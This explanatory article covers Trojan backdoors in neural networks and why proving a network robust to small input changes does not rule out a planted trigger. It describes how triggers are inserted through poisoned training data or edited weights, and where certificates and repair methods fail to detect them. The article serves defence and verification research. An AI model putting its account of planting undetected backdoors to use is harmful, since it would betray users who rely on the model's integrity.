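# Ruling out a specific Trojan trigger and proving robustness to input perturbation: why one does not give the other

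## What are a Trojan trigger, an input perturbation and a verified property?

A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the network works as expected. Neural-network verification is the attempt to prove statements about a network for every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Researchers developed most verification programs to check whether a slight change to an ordinary input could flip the network's output. In 2022 two groups also applied such programs to Trojans. Because the two uses look alike, it is easy to mistake one kind of proof for the other.

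Most of the formal results concern image classifiers. Pham and Sun (2022) give the usual description in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*. An image is an array of numbers from 0 to 255, which programmers normally divide by 255 so that in a grey image 0 is black and 1 is white. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit becomes a list of 784 numbers, and a classifier is a function from such lists to labels. The network computes this function in layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a score for each of the ten digits, and the label is the digit with the highest score.

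Pham and Sun's running example is a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each and 8,180 weights and constants in total. These numbers stay fixed after training, so anyone who has the network can find its label for a given image by running it, but there are far too many possible images to check them all this way.

### How a Trojan gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the method for inserting a Trojan that later work still uses as its reference point. It focused on the risks of outsourcing. Training takes weeks on many processors, so users hand the job to a cloud provider or start from a network that someone else has already trained. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists three openings for an attack, which are training data, computers and trained networks supplied by others.

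The attacker stamps a pattern on a fraction of the training images (Pham and Sun give 20% as an example) and gives those images the label that the pattern is meant to force. Training then proceeds as usual. The network learns the ordinary task from the clean images and learns to associate the pattern with the label from the stamped ones. Gu and his co-authors showed that such a network can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on the user's own training and validation samples. A user who measures accuracy before accepting the network will not notice the attack, because none of the validation images carries the pattern.

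An attacker with access to the finished network can also insert a Trojan by editing the weights instead of poisoning the training data. Wang and colleagues describe a method in which the attacker uses a greedy search to select weights in a face-recognition network and then alters them, aiming to let unauthorised people through while the system keeps working for everyone else. How the Trojan was inserted makes little difference to someone who receives a network and wants to check it, because they have only the weights to examine.

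Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label every handwritten digit as a 7 when the image has a white square, three pixels by three, in its bottom-right corner. The *trigger* is those nine pixels, including their values and position. Stamping it on an image overwrites that corner and leaves the rest unchanged. The *target label* is 7. In *VPN*, Youcheng Sun (not Jun Sun, Pham's co-author), Usman and colleagues (2022) trained four digit classifiers of this kind, with a white square in that corner and 7 as the target. The four networks classified between 92.0% and 98.7% of clean images correctly.

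A planted trigger rarely works on every image, so researchers report an *attack success rate*, which is the share of inputs not already given the target label that receive it once the trigger is added. Sun and colleagues report rates between 98.9% and 99.9% for their four networks, but they count all stamped test images, including the roughly one in ten that really are 7s. Counted this way, a patch with no effect would score about 10% on an accurate network. The two methods give nearly the same result at 99%, but a reported 40% could mean that only a third of the other digits had changed label.

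### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An *adversarial example* is an image that an attacker has changed so that a network labels it wrongly. The attacker computes the change for that one image and does not need to tamper with the network or its training. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. It does not have to work on other images, and in the basic form of the attack any wrong label will do.

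According to Sun and colleagues, an adversarial attack succeeds once it fools the network on an individual input, while a Trojan requires one change that sends a whole set of inputs to the same target. Pham and Sun expect that a search for a patch that forces the target label on a single image will very probably find one, because networks are so easy to fool one image at a time. Such a patch would be an adversarial example in the shape of a trigger, so finding it would not be evidence of a Trojan.

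To state how large a change the attacker may make, researchers use one of three measures:

- L0 is the number of pixels that changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity measures rank changes differently. The white square, stamped on a black corner, changes nine pixels by 1 each, so its L0 size is 9, its L2 size is 3 and its L-infinity size is 1, the largest possible. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 leaves the digit legible and has an L0 size of 784, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. The two changes are nearly equal in L2 size, but the square is ten times larger in L-infinity size and 87 times smaller in L0 size. The phrase "robust to small changes" therefore has no definite meaning without a measure and a bound.

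*Local robustness is* the property that verification researchers have studied most. A network is locally robust at a given image, for a given bound, if no change to the image within that bound alters the label the network assigns. The images that the bound allows form the *perturbation set*. A proof for one handwritten 3 at an L-infinity bound of 0.1 does not cover a bound of 0.2 or another handwritten 3.

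Plain testing cannot establish even this modest property. A bound of 0.1 allows each pixel's brightness to change by about 25 steps up or down, and every pixel can change independently, so the number of allowed versions of one digit image has more than a thousand decimal digits.

### What a verifier does

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a *specification*, the exact statement to prove or refute. For local robustness, the specification gives a range for each pixel and the label the network must assign to every image within those ranges. The verifier can return one of three answers.

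"Proved" means the statement holds for every input in the stated ranges. "Refuted" comes with a *counterexample*, an input on which the statement fails, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. "Unknown" means the program has established neither. Tools name these outcomes differently; Pham and Sun use SAFE, UNSAFE and UNKNOWN. A verifier is *sound* if it never proves a false statement, and *complete* if it always reaches "proved" or "refuted" given enough time. Even when the method is sound, the software that implements it can contain errors.

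The third answer follows from how verifiers handle so many inputs. Finding the exact set of values that a network can produce takes too much computation for all but small networks, so the program uses *over-approximation*, which means computing a simpler shape that certainly contains the whole set. If the shape contains no forbidden output, neither does the true set, and the proof holds. If the shape does contain a forbidden output, the network may really be able to produce it, or it may lie in the part of the shape outside the true set. The shape alone is not enough to determine which.

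For example, suppose a toy network has one input between 0 and 1. Two hidden neurons each copy the input, and the output is the first neuron minus the second, so it is always exactly 0. The specification requires the output to stay below 0.4. A verifier that records only a range for each neuron gives both neurons the range 0 to 1. It doesn't record that they are always equal, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. Because that range extends past 0.4, the verifier can't prove the property. It can't find a counterexample either, because the property is true, so it returns "unknown".

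The verifier can get around this by splitting the problem into pieces. If it splits the input range into quarters, the two neurons can differ by at most 0.25 within each quarter, so the output range shrinks to −0.25 to 0.25 and the proof succeeds. Researchers call the systematic version of this branch and bound. Many tools split on the state of individual ReLU neurons (positive or zero) instead of on the inputs. Tighter shapes also help. Pham and Sun use one called DeepPoly, which keeps some of the relations between neurons that plain ranges discard. But each further split can double the number of pieces, so on a large network the verifier often runs out of time and again returns "unknown".

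### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best public measure is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on equal-cost hardware with a time limit for each specification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools and 3,618 problem instances. A proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN, which combines fast over-approximation on graphics processors with branch and bound, won overall. Its results on four of the image benchmarks follow.

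| Networks | Parameters | Specifications | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network has the best record and the smallest ones have the worst, so parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends at least as much on which inputs the specification allows to vary. Some of the eighteen VGG-16 specifications let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 inputs change. The time limit for each averaged twenty minutes, compared with 100 seconds for the ResNets and transformers. The designers of the ResNet and transformer benchmarks also removed images that a basic method could already settle,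 which makes the rates look worse than they would on an ordinary sample. Architecture matters too, because a transformer's attention mechanism involves functions that are harder to bound tightly than ReLU.

A tool named ACT reported proving all 200 transformer specifications, which would change the last row if the result is correct. However, the benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier, because they removed nearly every case with a findable counterexample. The safer figure to quote is therefore 123.

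Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran a less filtered test on six convolutional networks that he had trained to be easy to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and about 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. For one of the networks, at an L-infinity bound of 2/255, the tool proved robustness on 66.0% of the images and timed out on 6.6%. The rest were images that the network already misclassified or for which a counterexample existed. The best tool in the competition settled 63.3% of sixty specifications drawn from these networks with a deliberate surplus of hard cases.

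*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that VGG-16 was already the largest network in the previous year's edition, so the maximum size has not grown recently. This shows only what the organisers posed, not the most that the tools could manage. The language networks are far smaller, with about 4,000 parameters each in the competition's sentence-classification benchmark. A separate language model first turns each sentence into thirty numbers, which the small network takes as input. The proof covers only the small network.

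Each specification in the table's four rows concerns one image and the changes someone might make to it. A Trojan specification must instead concern one trigger, or a family of triggers, and its effect on many images. Suppose a verifier reports a proof that no 3×3 patch in the bottom-right corner makes the digit classifier label the test digits as sevens. What can we conclude from that result?

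## How do the two properties differ when they are written out?

The claim that no 3×3 patch in the bottom-right corner makes the classifier label the test digits as sevens has two readings. The weaker one is that no single patch turns all the test digits into sevens, and the stronger one is that no patch turns any test digit into a seven, even if the attacker designs it for that digit. A network can satisfy the weaker claim and badly fail the stronger one, so it helps to write both out in symbols.

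Let f(x) be the label the network gives to an image x, and let x[τ] be x with the trigger τ stamped on it. D is a finite test set that excludes images the network already gives the target label t. F is a family of triggers, such as all 3×3 patches in that corner. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

| Statement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| One known trigger τ₀ fails | ∃x ∈ D: f(x[τ₀]) ≠ t | There is a test image on which this trigger does not produce the target label. |
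| Local robustness at x₀ | ∀x′ within ε of x₀: f(x′) = f(x₀) | Every change within the bound ε leaves the label of this image as it was. |
| No shared trigger | ∀τ ∈ F ∃x ∈ D: f(x[τ]) ≠ t | For every trigger in the family there is a test image on which it fails. |
| No tailored trigger | ∀x ∈ D ∀τ ∈ F: f(x[τ]) ≠ t | No test image receives the target label, even from a trigger made for it. |

The formula for local robustness follows Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, who calls the property classification robustness.

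Checking one known trigger doesn't require a verifier. The trigger fixes all nine pixels, so only the image varies, and D is a list of images. A tester can stamp the trigger on each image, run the network once, and read the label. For 10,000 digits that takes 10,000 runs, and the answer is exact for those digits. VPN, a tool by Sun and colleagues, tests each candidate trigger this way. The number of digits on which the trigger fails matters more than whether the formula holds, because a trigger that fails on one digit in 10,000 satisfies the formula and is still a very effective attack.

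For the same reason, Sun and colleagues let a trigger miss up to k test images and still count as working. Ruling out a shared trigger then means proving this:

∀τ ∈ F: f(x[τ]) ≠ t for more than k images x ∈ D

With k = 0, this is the formula for "no shared trigger". If k is one less than the number of images, every trigger must fail on every image, which is the formula for "no tailored trigger". Sun and colleagues used this second setting in their digit experiments, with sixteen images and k = 15, so the search could stop as soon as it found a patch that worked on one image.

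To negate formulas of this kind, one swaps ∀ and ∃ throughout and reverses the condition at the end. The negation of "no shared trigger" is:

∃τ ∈ F ∀x ∈ D: f(x[τ]) = t

A counterexample to "no shared trigger" is a single trigger that works on every image. A counterexample to local robustness is a single altered image, and a counterexample to "no tailored trigger" is a patch that works on one image and perhaps on no others.

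Local robustness and "no tailored trigger" both contain only ∀, and a verifier can treat them in much the same way. For each test image, it lets the nine patch pixels take any value and tries to prove that the network never outputs t. Pham and Sun regard an adversarial attack as a restricted form of a trigger that varies with the input, so proving the absence of all such triggers would include proving local robustness. They expect ruling out all these triggers to be much harder and leave it out of their work.

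### One patch for all images or one for each

A network with two input pixels, a and b, is enough to show the difference between "no shared trigger" and "no tailored trigger". Two ReLU neurons compute |b − a| as ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a − b). This sum is the score of the ordinary label, and the target label has a constant score of 0.3, so the network outputs the target label when |b − a| is below 0.3.

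The test set has two images, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. Pixel b is normally 0.5 in both, so |b − a| is 0.5 and neither image receives the target label. The attacker's patch covers pixel b only.

| Patch value b | Image with a = 0 | Image with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | difference 0.1, target | difference 0.9, ordinary |
| 0.5 | difference 0.5, ordinary | difference 0.5, ordinary |
| 0.9 | difference 0.9, ordinary | difference 0.1, target |

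A patch works on the image with a = 0 only if b is below 0.3, and on the image with a = 1 only if b is above 0.7. No value of b meets both conditions, so the network has no shared trigger. Each image still has a patch that works on it, so "no tailored trigger" is false for both. The two properties differ in the order of their quantifiers. It is true here that for every image there is a patch that works, but false that there is one patch that works on every image.

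Local robustness gives a third result on the same network, and it depends on the bound. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the difference can shrink from 0.5 to no less than 0.3, which is not below the threshold of 0.3, so both images are locally robust. If each may change by up to 0.2, the difference can shrink to 0.1, so neither image is locally robust.

The implication does hold in one direction. If no image has a working patch, then no patch can work on all of them. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) starts from this fact and studies changes that an attacker adds identically to every image, including Trojan triggers of bounded size. If a verifier proves that a network keeps a certain accuracy when the attacker may choose a separate change for each image, the network keeps at least that accuracy when the attacker must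 use one change for all. The guarantee is valid but, in the paper's words, "overly conservative", because it also covers attacks that vary from image to image, while a trigger stays the same.

In the two-pixel example this conservatism is fatal. A verifier that takes the images separately finds a working patch for each and can never prove that no shared one exists. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, describe the same situation for two images and offer a remedy, which is to reason about both runs of the network together. On the example it comes down to a line of arithmetic. Call the ordinary score minus the target score the margin, so that a patch works on an image when the margin is negative. For b between 0 and 1, the margins are:

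- b − 0.3 for the image with a = 0
- 0.7 − b for the image with a = 1

Either margin can fall to −0.3, but their average is 0.2 for every b, so they can't both be negative. This proves that there is no shared trigger. Margins in real networks are not this simple, so Banerjee and Singh's tool, RACoon, first computes a linear lower bound on each margin. It then looks for a weighted average of the bounds that never goes below zero, adjusting the bounds and the weights together.

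With only one image in D, the two claims are the same. Adding images makes "no shared trigger" easier to satisfy, because a shared trigger must work on every image, but makes "no tailored trigger" harder to satisfy. A proof that no patch works on all of sixteen images therefore also holds for any larger set that contains those sixteen. However, it doesn't rule out a patch that fails on one of the sixteen and works on every other image.

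### How hard each property is to decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check fast, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast program can translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for a complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in its class. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

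Wurm proved in 2024 that deciding local robustness is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks under the L-infinity norm. The problem belongs to co-NP because a "no" comes with a counterexample. The counterexample's pixel values might have too many digits to write down, so Wurm's certificate instead lists whether each ReLU's output is zero or positive, and names the condition that fails. Once those choices are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly test whether a matching image exists.

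The search for a shared trigger is harder if the trigger must work on a whole region of images instead of a list. The result is recent. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a preprint of 25 September 2026, writes a range of security questions in one schema:

Q₁ p ∈ P  Q₂ x ∈ A: Φ(Nₚ, x)

Here p is something that alters the situation, such as a trigger, and P is the set of values it may take. Nₚ is the network under that alteration, x is an input from a region A, and each Q is either ∀ or ∃. Φ is a condition on the network's output that linear inequalities can express. Local robustness needs no p and has the single quantifier ∀x. Trigger detection has the form ∃τ ∀x, where τ is the trigger. In Wurm's exact version, the network, the patch position, the target label and a finite alphabet of allowed pixel values, such as the 256 brightness levels of stored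 images, are given. The problem is to decide whether some choice of patch values makes the network output the target label for every image in A. Pixels outside the patch may take any real values that A allows.

Wurm proved that this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. NP and co-NP form the first level. A "yes" answer to the trigger question has an obvious certificate, the trigger itself, but nobody knows how to check it quickly, because deciding whether it works on every image in a continuous region is itself a co-NP problem. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it had an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any co-NP question in one step. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) gives this definition and adds that researchers believe the class is strictly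 larger than NP and co-NP. Each further switch between ∃ and ∀ adds a level to the hierarchy.

The easy half of the proof shows that trigger detection lies no higher than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A trigger from a finite alphabet is short enough to write down, and checking whether it works is in co-NP. To show that trigger detection lies no lower, Wurm starts from a problem known to be complete for the class: given a Boolean formula ψ with two groups of variables, u and v, is there a setting of the u's that makes ψ true for every setting of the v's? The proof then turns the formula into a network.

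1. Take φ, the negation of ψ, and write it as m clauses that must all hold. The question becomes whether some setting of the u's leaves φ impossible to satisfy, whatever the v's are.
2. Build a ReLU network with one input pixel per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, whose ordinary score is the number of clauses that hold. Wurm arranges the neurons so that an in-between value never scores higher than the 0 or 1 it rounds to.
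3. Give the target label a constant score of m − ½. If all m clauses hold, the ordinary label wins. If no setting of the remaining pixels can make them all hold, the target label wins everywhere.
4. Let the patch cover the u pixels, with 0 and 1 as the allowed values. The v pixels are the rest of the image.

For instance, let φ consist of the two clauses "u or v" and "u or not v", so that the target label has a score of 1.5. When the patch pixel u is 0, the clauses reduce to "v" and "not v". At most one of these can hold, so the ordinary score never exceeds 1 and every image receives the target label. When u is 1, both clauses hold and no image receives the target label. The value 0 is therefore a working trigger, and it is also the value of u that makes φ unsatisfiable. The same correspondence holds for any formula, so a method that always detected triggers would also solve the original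 problem.

A similar, older result makes the theorem less surprising. A *sufficient reason* is a part of an input that fixes the network's output whatever the rest of the input is, much like a trigger. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ordinary multilayer networks, while checking a given one is co-NP-complete. Wurm discloses that he used a language model to draft arguments for the preprint and says that he checked every proof himself, and the proof of this theorem is short enough for readers to check too.

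Wurm concludes that trigger detection is provably harder than robustness certification. If a program could always detect triggers with a number of calls to a robustness verifier that grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that its higher levels would all be the same class. The proof that detection is harder therefore assumes that the hierarchy does not collapse, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The theorem is also about the worst case, so many actual networks may be easy.

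The theorem also does not apply to a patch of fixed size, such as 3×3, because the patch in the proof grows with the formula. A patch of nine pixels with 256 levels each has 256⁹ possible values, about 4.7 × 10²¹. Nobody could run a verifier call for each of them, but doing so counts as fast in complexity theory because the number of calls does not depend on the size of the network. It is also an open question whether the problem is equally hard when trigger pixels may take any real value. The problem still lies no higher than the second level, but Wurm shows that his translation breaks down, because a value halfway between 0 and 1 lets the attacker avoid choosing either.

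Reversing the order of the quantifiers to ∀x ∃τ gives a different problem, which Wurm calls universal vulnerability. The task is to decide whether every image in the region has some small change of its own that alters its label. This problem also lies no higher than the second level, in the class that begins with ∀, and its exact difficulty is unknown.

### What changes with a finite test set

Pham and Sun and Sun and colleagues define a trigger's success on a finite test set, and this removes a quantifier. If D contains the images x₁ to xₙ, "for every image in D" is shorthand for a list of n conditions, and the trigger question becomes:

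∃τ ∈ F: f(x₁[τ]) = t and f(x₂[τ]) = t and … and f(xₙ[τ]) = t

Only the quantifier ∃ is left. To put the question to a verifier, one can place n copies of the network side by side and treat them as one large network. Each copy has the pixels of its own image built in as constants, except where the patch goes. The patch pixels are the only free inputs, and all n copies share them. The verifier then checks whether some choice of patch pixels makes every copy output t, a condition that can be written as linear inequalities on the scores.

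This is the *reachability* problem of deciding whether some allowed input leads to an allowed output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) shows that it is NP-complete, and that it remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer. So over a finite test set, the search for a shared trigger drops from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to NP, and proving that there is none drops to co-NP, the same class as local robustness. The argument is even shorter if pixel values come from a finite alphabet, because the trigger itself is the certificate and can be checked with n forward passes. Tolerating k misses doesn't change the complexity class, since the check can also count misses. For a real-valued trigger, the certificate lists the state of every ReLU in every copy of the network, as in Wurm's proof for local robustness.

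In his 2026 preprint, Wurm describes the problem that Pham and Sun address as essentially the same as his own, and presents the theorem as a lower bound on the computation their procedure needs. That seems too strong, because a single call to a complete verifier, on the network made of n copies, would settle the finite version for ReLU networks at a given patch position. The extra level appears only when the claim covers every image in a continuous region.

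The finite version can still be hard to solve, even though it is in a lower complexity class. Banerjee and Singh point out that an exact encoding can need one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU in each copy of the network, and that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Pham and Sun's small running example has 30 ReLUs, so five test images would need up to 150 variables, and 10,000 images up to 300,000. Zeng and colleagues avoid this growth by first replacing each copy with linear bounds in the shared change, so the number of yes-or-no variables depends on the number of images and labels, not on the size of the network. Because the bounds are approximate, the method can fail to prove a true claim. The proof also covers only the images in the batch unless a separate statistical argument extends it.

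## Does ruling out one trigger rule out any other attack?

A proof about a network covers a specific set of cases, including every subset, but nothing outside that set. If no change of up to 0.2 per pixel alters an image's label, then no change of up to 0.1 does either, but a change of 0.3 might. The same is true of a proof about a family of shared triggers. If it rules out every patch in the bottom-right corner, it also rules out a white patch there, but not a patch in the top-left corner.

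### A network with three pixels

Consider an image with three pixels, a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. The network computes

a − 0.5 + 10·ReLU(b − 0.9)

and outputs class 1 when the result is positive and class 0 otherwise. Pixel a carries the ordinary task, since a bright a means class 1. The term with b is the Trojan. It stays at zero until b passes 0.9, and at b = 1 it adds 1 to the score, which is enough to give class 1 whatever a is. Pixel c has no effect.

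Suppose a defender suspects a trigger on pixel c. The formula doesn't contain c, so the defender can prove that no value of c forces class 1. But an attacker can still get class 1 on every image by setting b to 1.

Suppose the defender checks robustness instead. For the image (0.2, 0, 0), a change of up to 0.1 per pixel can raise a to 0.3 and b to 0.1. The score is then at most −0.2, so the label can't change and the image is locally robust. This proof doesn't rule out the Trojan, which is still there, because the trigger needs a change in b about nine times larger than the proof allows.

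Checking more images wouldn't help. In any test set where b is at most 0.8 and a is either at most 0.4 or above 0.6, every image is robust to changes of 0.1, but setting b to 1 still sends every image to class 1.

For the other direction, if we delete the term with b, the score becomes a − 0.5, and no patch on b or c can change the class. But raising a by 0.1 changes the class of the image (0.45, 0, 0), so the network is still not robust at that image.

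| Claim | With the Trojan | With the b term deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No value of c forces class 1 | true | true |
| No value of b forces class 1 | false | true |
| (0.2, 0, 0) is robust to changes of 0.1 | true | true |
| (0.45, 0, 0) is robust to changes of 0.1 | false | false |

Both robustness results are the same for the two networks, so they can't reveal which one has the Trojan. (A bright patch on pixel a forces class 1 in both networks, but it replaces the only pixel that the ordinary task uses.)

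### Removing a known trigger from a trained network

Defenders of real networks often try to remove a trigger they have found. They stamp it on clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the network a little further until the trigger stops working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other inputs could still be classified as the target label afterwards.

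They first measured how the original trigger shifts the network's internal features, by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of stamped images. Then, for each image separately, they searched for a change of at most 32/255 per pixel that raised the target label's score and pushed the features in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a repair method named BAN had cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, where guessing would give about 10%. The new changes succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After another repair method, NAD, the original trigger succeeded on 7% to 10% of images and the new changes on 63% to 85%.

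These results show that suppressing one trigger doesn't protect a network from other inputs that lead to the same label. Abad and colleagues computed each change for one image, so they showed that tailored triggers exist but left open whether a single alternative trigger works on many images. The results are weaker evidence that the old Trojan survived, because attackers can often push an ordinary network to a chosen label one image at a time too. The feature direction is supposed to distinguish a surviving Trojan from this ordinary vulnerability, but the search rewards movement in that direction, so finding such movement is partly a product of the search itself.

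In a second experiment in the paper, the attack this time accepted any wrong label, and the Trojan's target label was among the least frequent results. With a Trojan whose trigger slightly warps the image, only 1.03% of CIFAR-10 images were given the target label. Abad and colleagues explain that such an attack crosses the nearest boundary between labels, and the region that the Trojan uses is far from most images. Similarly, in the three-pixel network, the shortest route from (0.45, 0, 0) to class 1 is through a, and an attack that takes it never comes near the Trojan. So the fact that adversarial examples rarely lead to a label is no evidence that the label isn't a Trojan's target.

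### Comparing the sets on a real image

On a 28 by 28 digit, the white 3×3 square in a black corner and the shift of 0.1 in every pixel are almost equal in L2 size, but neither of the usual proofs covers both. A robustness proof at an L-infinity bound of 0.1 doesn't cover the square, because the square changes nine pixels by more than 0.1, and a proof about all patches in that corner doesn't cover the shift, which changes 775 pixels outside the patch. The two proofs overlap only on changes of at most 0.1 per pixel that are confined to the nine corner pixels, so the robustness proof rules out a trigger in that corner only if the trigger is nearly invisible.

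One could enlarge the robustness claim until it contains the square, but then it usually becomes false:

- Under L-infinity, the bound would have to be 1. That allows every possible image, so only a network that gives all images the same label could satisfy the claim.
- Under L2, a bound of 3 is enough. But a line nine pixels long and one pixel thick has the same size, and across the top of a 1 it can make a 7.
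- Under L0, a bound of 9 covers every 3×3 patch at every position. It also covers the line, along with every other way of choosing nine pixels out of 784, of which there are about 3 × 10²⁰.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) point out that a certified defence can spoil a classifier, because some small changes ought to change the label. Their example is a line added at the top of a 1.

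Whether a set contains a trigger also depends on the image. Stamping a white square on a corner whose pixels are already at 0.95 changes them by only 0.05, which is within the 0.1 bound. So the same proof can cover a trigger on a photograph with a pale sky but not on a night scene.

### What a robustness certificate does guarantee

When the perturbation set does contain the stamped version of each image, the certificate bounds the attack success rate, measured on the test images that the network doesn't already give the target label. If a verifier proves that a share r of these images keep their labels throughout the set, adding the trigger can't change those labels, so the attack success rate is at most 1 − r.

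For example, if a classifier labels 1,000 of 10,000 digits as sevens and the verifier certifies 8,100 of the other 9,000, then r is 0.9. No trigger inside the set can then make the classifier label more than 10% of those 9,000 as sevens. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, or whether anyone planted one. The 10% is only an upper bound, because the 900 uncertified images may also resist every trigger.

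The bound can also be used in reverse, to show that a trigger lies outside the certified set. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained an MNIST digit classifier on data that contained a Trojan. They used interval bound propagation, a training method that tracks a range of values for each neuron and favours ranges that prove the network's robustness. The resulting network had certificates for 84.1% of test images against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. About a tenth of the images belong to the target class. Even if the verifier certified all of those, it must have certified at least about 82% of the rest, so a trigger within the 0.4 limit could succeed on at most about 18%. The actual trigger succeeded on 92.4%, so it must change some pixels by more than 0.4. A real network, like the toy one, can therefore have both a high certified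 score and a Trojan that nearly always works.

Zeng and colleagues tested one trigger that fit within a small perturbation bound and one that did not. They measured certified accuracy, the share of images for which the verifier proves the correct label under every perturbation within the bound. The first trigger was a faint pattern across the whole digit that changed no pixel by more than 5/255. Certified accuracy on the network with this trigger collapsed before the bound reached 5/255, while it stayed much higher on a network trained on clean data. The second trigger was a full-contrast patch. At the bounds they could certify, the network with this trigger and the clean network had similar certified accuracy.

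The 1 − r bound is looser than necessary when r comes from per-image certificates. When Zeng and colleagues required the same change to be applied to every image, certified accuracy on a four-layer digit network rose from 69.0% to 78.7% at a perturbation bound of 6/255. This lowered the upper limit on the share of images that any single change could spoil from 31% to 21%.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, found useful steps between the two extremes. They call a change "k-common" if it makes the network misclassify at least k inputs. Let κ be the number of inputs that the network misclassifies under the worst shared change. For any k up to κ, they prove that the average loss (the number that training tries to make small) from the worst shared change is no greater than the average of each input's worst loss from a k-common change. The bound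 gets tighter as k grows. With k = 1 it amounts to ordinary robustness training, which penalises every change that makes the network misclassify even one image. They trained networks with an approximation to k = 2, which penalises changes that also make the network misclassify another image in the batch. Accuracy on unaltered images was up to 10.3% higher than with earlier certified training, so much of the accuracy usually lost to certification is lost by defending against attacks that a fixed trigger can't carry out.

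The containment rule applies to all of these methods. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that a network with a robustness certificate is also safe from Trojans that act as universal perturbations and are small in the measure the certificate uses. They do not extend this to other Trojans, such as those that respond to a real object in the scene or a particular name in a film review. In the film example, the attacker does not change the review. The network already gives the original text the wrong label, so a robustness certificate for that text would only prove that the wrong label is stable.

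### Does adversarial training help against Trojans?

Most networks that engineers call robust have no certificate. They come from *adversarial training*, in which a program searches for the most damaging change to each training image within a set limit, and the network learns to label the changed image correctly. The search can miss the worst change, so this training doesn't prove the network robust, and the 1 − r bound doesn't apply until a verifier has certified the finished network. Adversarial training might still make a Trojan harder to plant.

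Weng and colleagues found the opposite. They stamped a small patch on 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels correct. They then compared the patch's success after ordinary and after adversarial training:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

On MNIST, even a one-pixel trigger's success rate rose from 12.2% to 57%. Certified training had a similar effect. Without it, the Trojan in the digit network with 84.1% certified images had succeeded on only 36.3%. Weng and colleagues think this happens because adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint patterns that a small change can erase. A bold patch that always appears with the same label survives such changes, so the network relies on it more. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2020),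 which published the paper, would have preferred it to claim only that robust networks pick up triggers more readily when the stamped images have correct labels, rather than a general trade-off.

With wrong labels, the result can reverse. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports an experiment, repeated in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), in which the trigger worked on 100% of images after ordinary training at every level of poisoning, but on only 0% to 5% after adversarial training. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the adversarially trained network got 7% of its training images wrong, compared with 1% for the ordinary network, as though it had not learned the stamped images. Its training error rose with the amount of poison, up to 33%, while its error on clean test images never passed 6%.

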